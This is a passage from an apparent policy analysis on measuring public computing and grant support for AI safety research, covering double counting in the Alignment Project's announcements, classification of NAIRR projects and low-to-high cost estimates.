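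The 6.5% share depends heavily on what counts as a result. About $2.6 billion of the $3.7 billion is grant money that XSEDE's users won. Snapp-Childs and colleagues calculated this amount by multiplying the $4.5 billion these researchers received by 58%, the proportion of lead researchers in a survey who called XSEDE important to getting grants. But grants pay for research and are not normally one of its results. If these researchers had not won the money, funders would probably have given much of it to others.

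Without the grants, the minimum share of credit needed to cover XSEDE's cost rises to 23%. Another $1 billion of the total is a rough value for protecting the environment. Excluding that too leaves $92 million, which would not cover XSEDE's cost even if XSEDE received full credit for it. The method makes clear what nobody can measure, but it can't correct a doubtful valuation.

The same reasoning can test whether arranging private support was worthwhile. If AISI's selection work cost £305,000 and OpenAI and Amazon together provided up to £10.6 million, the work paid for itself as long as at least 3% of that sum would not otherwise have reached alignment research. That seems very likely. But 3% is only the break-even point and doesn't estimate how much AISI achieved, so it can't be used to divide the credit in a ledger.

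### How one contribution becomes several

Even with a clear attribution rule, the same support can enter a count more than once. The most common ways are:

- **A machine's purchase and its hours.** A count can include the £225 million purchase of Isambard-AI or its hours at £1.57 each, but not both.
- **A grant and the computing it buys.** The Alignment Project lets teams spend their grants on computing. If a £300,000 grant includes £50,000 for cloud time, the support is £300,000, not £350,000.
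- **A donation announced by both the company and the government.** OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million, and the British government announced £5.6 million from OpenAI. They are the same money, but software that looks for identical amounts would miss the match.

The Alignment Project has examples of most of these problems. The ledger shows what happens if someone collects the announcements and adds them up.

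| Announcement | Amount added carelessly | Amount to count |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, July 2025: launch total | £15 million | Nothing, as the later total includes it |
| UK government, July 2025: Amazon credits | £5 million | £0 to £5 million |
| Government of Canada, July 2025: C$1 million | £0.5 million | Nothing, as the total includes it |
| UK government, February 2026: new total | £27 million | £27 million |
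| OpenAI, February 2026: $7.5 million | £5.6 million | Nothing, as the total includes it |
| CIFAR, February 2026: C$1 million | £0.5 million | Nothing, as it is probably Canada's original contribution |
| Total | £53.6 million | £27 million to £32 million |

Careless counting gives a total 1.7 to 2 times as large as careful counting does, even though every amount added comes from an official announcement. Most of the excess comes from adding the launch total to the later total.

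CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, handles Canada's contribution. Its projects can also be counted twice, because four Canadian projects are part of both the Alignment Project and CIFAR's own safety programme (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Adding the Alignment Project's 60 projects to CIFAR's 16 gives 76, but if the 60 include those four, as seems likely, there are only 72.

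The four projects also show why a pledge and a sum of awards may differ. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Together they have C$660,000 now and would have C$1.32 million if all four were extended, and neither figure matches the C$1 million in the headline. A count of awards should use C$660,000 until CIFAR confirms the extensions.

Adding an organisation's budget to the schemes it funds may count the same money twice. AISI's contribution to the Alignment Project probably comes out of its £66 million annual budget. ARIA's contribution to the coalition might come from its separate £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, or from another budget. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant and is also listed as a backer in its own right, so its accounts may include OpenAI's money. In each case, whoever does the counting needs to trace the money to the original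 payer and record it there.

AISI requires applicants to declare any other funding for the same project, and those declarations could reveal many overlaps. Each grant agreement is between the research organisation and its funder or funders, so AISI should also know who pays for each project, even though its published totals combine all the funders' money.

### What double counting does to a ratio

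People often compare spending on AI safety with spending on AI capability (work to make AI systems more powerful or useful). A shared supercomputer can easily be counted on both sides of that comparison.

Suppose a government spends £14 million a year on safety grants and £140 million on capability research. It also has a supercomputer that costs £60 million a year, about as much as Isambard-AI. Safety projects use 10% of the machine, worth £6 million, and capability projects use the rest. The government's total spending is £214 million.

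| How the machine is counted | Capability | Safety | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it as capability | £200 million | £14 million | 14.3 to 1 | £214 million |
| All of it as capability, and the safety hours again as safety | £200 million | £20 million | 10 to 1 | £220 million |
| Each hour once, according to its use | £194 million | £20 million | 9.7 to 1 | £214 million |
| All of it as capability and all of it as safety | £200 million | £74 million | 2.7 to 1 | £274 million |

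Counting only the safety hours twice has little effect on the ratio here, because those hours are a small part of the capability figure. But if safety projects used half of the machine, the correct ratio would be 3.9 to 1, and the double count would give 4.5 to 1.

Counting the whole machine twice makes a much bigger difference. This mistake would occur if someone recorded AISI's £1.5 billion of priority access as safety support and left the same machines in the national figure for AI investment.

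A correct total doesn't guarantee a correct ratio, either. The top row of the ledger adds up to what the government spent, but it overstates the gap between capability and safety because it leaves out the safety teams' computing time. The ledger also counts every hour not used for safety as capability. On a real machine, many hours go to subjects such as medicine and fusion energy. If £30 million of the machine's annual cost went to such research, capability spending would fall to £164 million and the ratio to 8.2 to 1.

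## Picking out the safety projects and adding up a total

NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, was for work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of the executive order behind the scheme. Not all 35 projects in that round were safety research. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists studies of language model safety, but also a project that mapped permafrost from satellite images and another that used AI to identify farm pests.

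### How the theme changed

The first call listed five kinds of research aim:

- testing and verifying AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to attack
- ensuring that models act in line with society's values and obey safety guarantees.

The NAIRR Pilot also told applicants that it might "secondarily" consider projects on healthcare, the environment, education or any other area of research. Fit with the theme was only one of six criteria, and the others covered practical matters such as whether the team was ready and needed the computing. A well-prepared team could therefore win with a project that had little to do with safety. The Sanghani Center's *Virginia Tech faculty receive National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot awards* (2024) describes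 one such project, Lake-GPT, a general-purpose model for aquatic science.

The available machines may also have favoured science. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* notes that researchers could request the Summit supercomputer only for projects that needed at least 20% of it, or about 5,500 GPUs, which is far more than most safety experiments could use.

Later calls gave safety less prominence. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility lists 13 focus areas for the call that opened in May 2024, including "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" alongside cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing. By January 2026 there were six areas, none specifically for safety. Dahan and colleagues put "interpretability, security and trust" in the same area as AI methods for scientific discovery.

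The goals of the whole scheme changed too. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists one as "Advance public trust in AI", which is not the same as making AI safe. NSF now uses the words "interpretability, security and trust" for this goal as well.

Yet NAIRR kept supporting safety research. Nussbaum (2026) reports in *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant* that a new award went to a Florida Atlantic University team that defends AI models against jailbreaks, which are instructions that make a model ignore its safeguards. A count based on the themes of the calls would include the permafrost maps but leave out this project.

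Searching titles for keywords isn't much better. A search for "safety" or "trustworthy" would pick up the Trustworthy Multi Scale Adaptive Turbulence Foundation Model, a NAIRR project on the physics of fluids that ORNL describes in *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*. The same search would miss "Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective", a project that Antypas lists among NAIRR's highlights.

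### Why the share should be taken in hours

Suppose a scheme gives ten safety projects 10,000 GPU-hours each and one climate project 900,000. Safety accounts for 91% of the projects but only 10% of the computing. If those million GPU-hours cost the scheme $2 million to run, safety research received $200,000 worth of support. Using the share of projects instead would give about $1.8 million, which is nine times too high.

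Science awards can be that large. INCITE, a separate Department of Energy programme, allocates time on some of the world's biggest supercomputers. Argonne National Laboratory's list of 2025 INCITE awards includes 780,000 node-hours for "trustworthy and scalable AI-driven modeling of molten salts". Even if each node had only one GPU, that would be 78 times the Florida team's award.

A field's share of projects can differ from its share of funding even when awards are of similar size. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) classifies 58,746 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health and finds that 15.9% involve AI. The average AI project received $675,129 and the average other project $595,135, so AI's share of the money was 17.7%. Computing awards vary far more in size than these grants do, so the two shares can differ much more.

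A share calculated by hours makes sense only if all the hours are for the same kind of chip. NSF has already converted the NAIRR hours to their equivalent on Nvidia's A100, and Antypas presented the allocations by scientific field in those units. But a field such as computer science can include both safety research and work that makes AI more powerful, so someone still has to classify the individual projects.

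### Classifying real projects

Under the narrow definition used here, a project counts if its main aim is to understand or prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm caused by attackers who manipulate them. The broad definition adds work on making AI reliable, fair, private or easier to interpret, which covers most of what the first NAIRR call asked for. A project can count as half if safety is only one of its main aims.

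| Project | GPU-hours awarded | Narrow | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing image-and-text models to follow safety rules (New York University) | 50,000 | All | All | The main aim is to keep models within safety limits |
| Defending models against jailbreaks and false answers (Florida Atlantic) | 10,000 | Half | All | Jailbreaks can enable serious harm, but false answers are mostly a reliability problem |
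| Testing compressed language models (Utah) | 20,000 | None | All | The team measures accuracy, robustness and bias, not serious harm |
| Making coding assistants insert malicious code (Louisiana at Lafayette) | Not given | All | All | Attackers could use the weakness to compromise other people's software |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (Northeastern) | Not given | Half | All | Seeing inside models helps safety research, but also other research on how they work |
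| Training robots from human feedback (Stanford) | Not given | None | Half | Safe behaviour around people is one of several aims |
| Monitoring patients in intensive care (Stanford) | Not given | None | Half | This is a medical project, but correcting bias is a key part of it |
| Modelling turbulence (Oak Ridge) | Not given | None | None | This is physics, despite the word "trustworthy" |
| Modelling proteins (Washington) | 5,000 | None | None | This is biology |

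The decision about the New York project matters most. NYU's engineering school, Tandon, says the team wants models to obey "safety constraints, societal values, and intended operating behaviors" without full retraining, which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. But the applications it lists are self-driving cars and autonomous vehicles for construction, mining and farming. Someone who considers these vehicles' safety ordinary product safety could reasonably enter "none" in the narrow column.

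The four projects with known hours received 85,000 in total. The narrow share is 55,000 hours, or 65%, but it falls to 5,000 hours, or 6%, if the New York project doesn't count. The broad share is 94%. None of these figures should be applied to NAIRR as a whole, because the four projects are just the ones whose hours somebody chose to publicise.

The Utah project is also debatable, even under the broad definition. The University of Utah says the team is testing ways to shrink language models until they can run on a laptop or phone, which could be seen as making AI more useful. The project is included in the table because the team is mainly studying how compression affects accuracy, robustness and bias.

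For the Stanford projects, "half" is a rough figure. Stanford HAI describes the robot team's main task as learning from human feedback what a robot's goals should be, and gives safety as one reason why it matters how the robot reaches them. The true fraction could be 20% or 70%. Choosing from three fixed values at least keeps the person doing the count from claiming more precision than an abstract can support.

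A title alone is often not enough to classify a project. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, for example, lists "CLEARBOX: Interpreting and Improving Multimodal LLMs". "Interpreting" suggests that it belongs under the broad definition, but "improving" could just mean better performance.

At five minutes per abstract, one person could classify all 800 or so NAIRR projects in about 67 hours. Two people should classify them separately and publish their disagreements, since those show how much the total depends on judgement. For much larger portfolios, language models can do the first sorting under human guidance, as they did for the 58,746 health projects.

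### The full formula

The complete calculation is

total = sum over projects and resources of (hours used × price × safety share × public share)

The total includes every resource each project uses, because one project can use several. By the end of March 2025, NAIRR had 266 projects with agency support and 172 with industry support, according to Antypas. There were about 350 approved projects, so roughly 90 probably had both kinds of support.

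Suppose a project uses 8,000 GPU-hours on a public machine and 3,000 donated by a company, both priced at $2 an hour, and half of its work concerns safety. The public machine's hours have a public share of 1, so they add 8,000 × $2 × 0.5 × 1 = $8,000 to the total. The donated hours add nothing because their public share is zero, but the safety-related half of their value, $3,000, can go on the separate line for brokered support.

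Hours used should come from the computing centre's records. If only the award is known, multiplying it by the typical rate of use on the same machine gives an estimate. The full award is likely to overstate the support. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates time on the country's national research computers, warns that applicants mostly request more GPU time than they need and then underuse it. If even the award is unknown, the project should go on a list of unpriced projects, because entering zero would suggest that it received nothing.

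The price is the cost-based or market value of an hour of machine time. If a machine has no published cost, the best substitute is the cost of a similar machine, adjusted for the difference in chip speed.

Canada shows that a scheme can easily provide this. The Alliance values a year's use of one standard GPU unit at C$1,167.07, including equipment and running costs, or about 13 cents an hour. Faster chips count as more units, so an hour on a chip rated at 12 units would cost C$1.60. The Alliance awarded 13,673 unit-years in 2025, so anyone can calculate that the awards were worth about C$16 million.

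The safety share is estimated by applying the chosen definition to the project's abstract. If a scheme funds only safety research, the share is close to 100% and its projects don't need to be classified. The AI Security Institute says that all 60 of the first awards in the UK-led Alignment Project were for alignment research. If an abstract is missing or too vague, the project can be counted at 0% in the low total and 100% in the high total.

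The public share is the fraction that public bodies paid for, under the payer rule from the attribution section. It is usually 100% for a government supercomputer and zero for company credits. When a machine has public and private funders whose shares are unknown, the count can again show both extremes.

### A low, middle and high total for NAIRR

The best public data on NAIRR's hours come from CSET, which used the programme's online list of current projects in June 2024. The list gave hours at that time, although the guidance for applicants doesn't mention them. The awards added up to about 3.3 million hours, of which some were GPU-hours, some were node-hours, and 750,000 were not assigned to a particular machine.

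Multiplying 3.3 million by a price per GPU-hour would therefore be wrong. Fortunately, CSET also worked out how many calculations the assigned hours could perform, at the machines' theoretical top speeds. The answer was 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 million billion billion calculations. Its comparison with Nvidia's H100 implies about 2.7 billion billion calculations per chip per hour. Dividing one by the other gives

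3.2 × 10²⁴ / 2.7 × 10¹⁸ = about 1.2 million H100-hours

If the 750,000 unassigned hours were on a similar mix of machines, they would bring this to 1.5 million.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours awarded | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | Calculated from CSET's figures; the high case adds the unassigned hours |
| Share of hours used | 50% | 70% | 100% | Assumption |
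| Price per H100-hour | $1 | $2 | $5 | Low and middle are assumptions; high is from the Florida award |
| Safety share, by hours | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumption |
| Public share | 100% | 100% | 100% | Government machines; assumed for the unassigned hours |
| Total support for safety research | $30,000 | $336,000 | $3.75 million | Product of the rows above |

The middle use rate is close to the 72% that one project on Britain's ARCHER2 achieved over two quarters. The $2 price is close to the full cost of an hour on Isambard-AI, and the $1 price is a little below the Canadian example. For the high price, Nussbaum values the Florida team's 10,000 hours at about $50,000 but doesn't explain where that figure comes from. It looks more like a commercial price than a cost.

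The safety share has the weakest basis. One check is to compare it with the New York award, which was 1.5% of the 3.3 million hours. A 5% share would take just over three awards of that size, a 20% share about 13, and a 50% share about 33. Since the first round had only 35 projects and several were plainly science projects, 50% is probably too high even under the broad definition, unless a few safety teams had very large awards.

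The high total is 125 times the low one because the ranges of its four terms multiply. The high estimate is 1.25 times the low one for the hours awarded, 2 times for the share used, 5 times for the price and 10 times for the safety share.

However, the four terms are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent, a standard way to combine them is to square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a factor of about 18 between the low and high ends, so the total would probably lie between about $80,000 and $1.4 million. This narrower range still depends on the assumptions in the table.

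Exact records of use would halve the original range. The price range comes largely from the choice between cost and market value, so choosing one and stating the choice removes most of that factor of 5. The remaining uncertainty is mainly in the safety share, which no one can narrow without reading the abstracts and knowing each project's hours.

The table covers only government computing awarded by June 2024. NAIRR has supported many more projects since then, so an up-to-date total would be much larger. That total can't be estimated by scaling up the $336,000, because the focus areas have changed and newer awards may differ in size.

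### What OpenAI's credits show

Another possible estimate of the safety share is 1.7%. This is OpenAI's offer of up to $1 million in credits for safety and related topics, divided by the $57.25 million in contributions that NAIRR's partners stated in dollars.

That figure is useful for checking claims about how much money companies set aside for safety. It isn't safety's share of the whole scheme, because the $57.25 million leaves out the government's computing time and the value of IBM's safety benchmarks and DARPA's tools for resisting attacks.

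More importantly, the 1.7% leaves out what safety researchers win in open competition. The Florida award came from a federally supported machine at Purdue University, and 20 awards like it would equal the value of OpenAI's maximum offer. If the middle case in the table used 1.7% as the safety share, the total would fall from $336,000 to about $29,000, less than the stated value of the Florida award alone.

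### What a scheme would have to publish

Anyone could repeat the count if a scheme published these fields for every award:

- a permanent award number, so that the same award can be recognised in other lists
- the title, the lead researcher and an abstract that states the project's main aims
- the machine or model, the type of chip and the unit of measurement
- the amount awarded and the amount used
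- the start and end dates
- the price per unit and whether it is based on cost or market value
- who paid for the resource, with shares if there were several funders
- the safety share, the definition behind it and the reason for the decision.

Other programmes already publish much of this list. INCITE (2024) gives each award's title, researchers, scientific discipline, machine, node-hours and summary. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada publishes its awards with the value of each unit.

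The amounts used should be easy to add. NAIRR takes applications through XRAS, software that XSEDE and ACCESS have also used. A sample record in XSEDE's *GET //v1/projects* has separate fields for the amounts allocated, used and remaining, and for the unit and dates. A scheme that uses this software would mostly need to make the fields public and keep them up to date.

The unit matters here too, since the Florida team's award was for 5,000 "service units", each worth two GPU-hours.

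The safety share is the only field that requires new work, and outside researchers can help with it. If the abstracts and hours are public, researchers can apply their own definitions of safety research and compare the results. For projects too sensitive to describe, such as some of the British AI Security Institute's tests, the scheme could publish one line a year with the number of projects, the total hours and the machine used.
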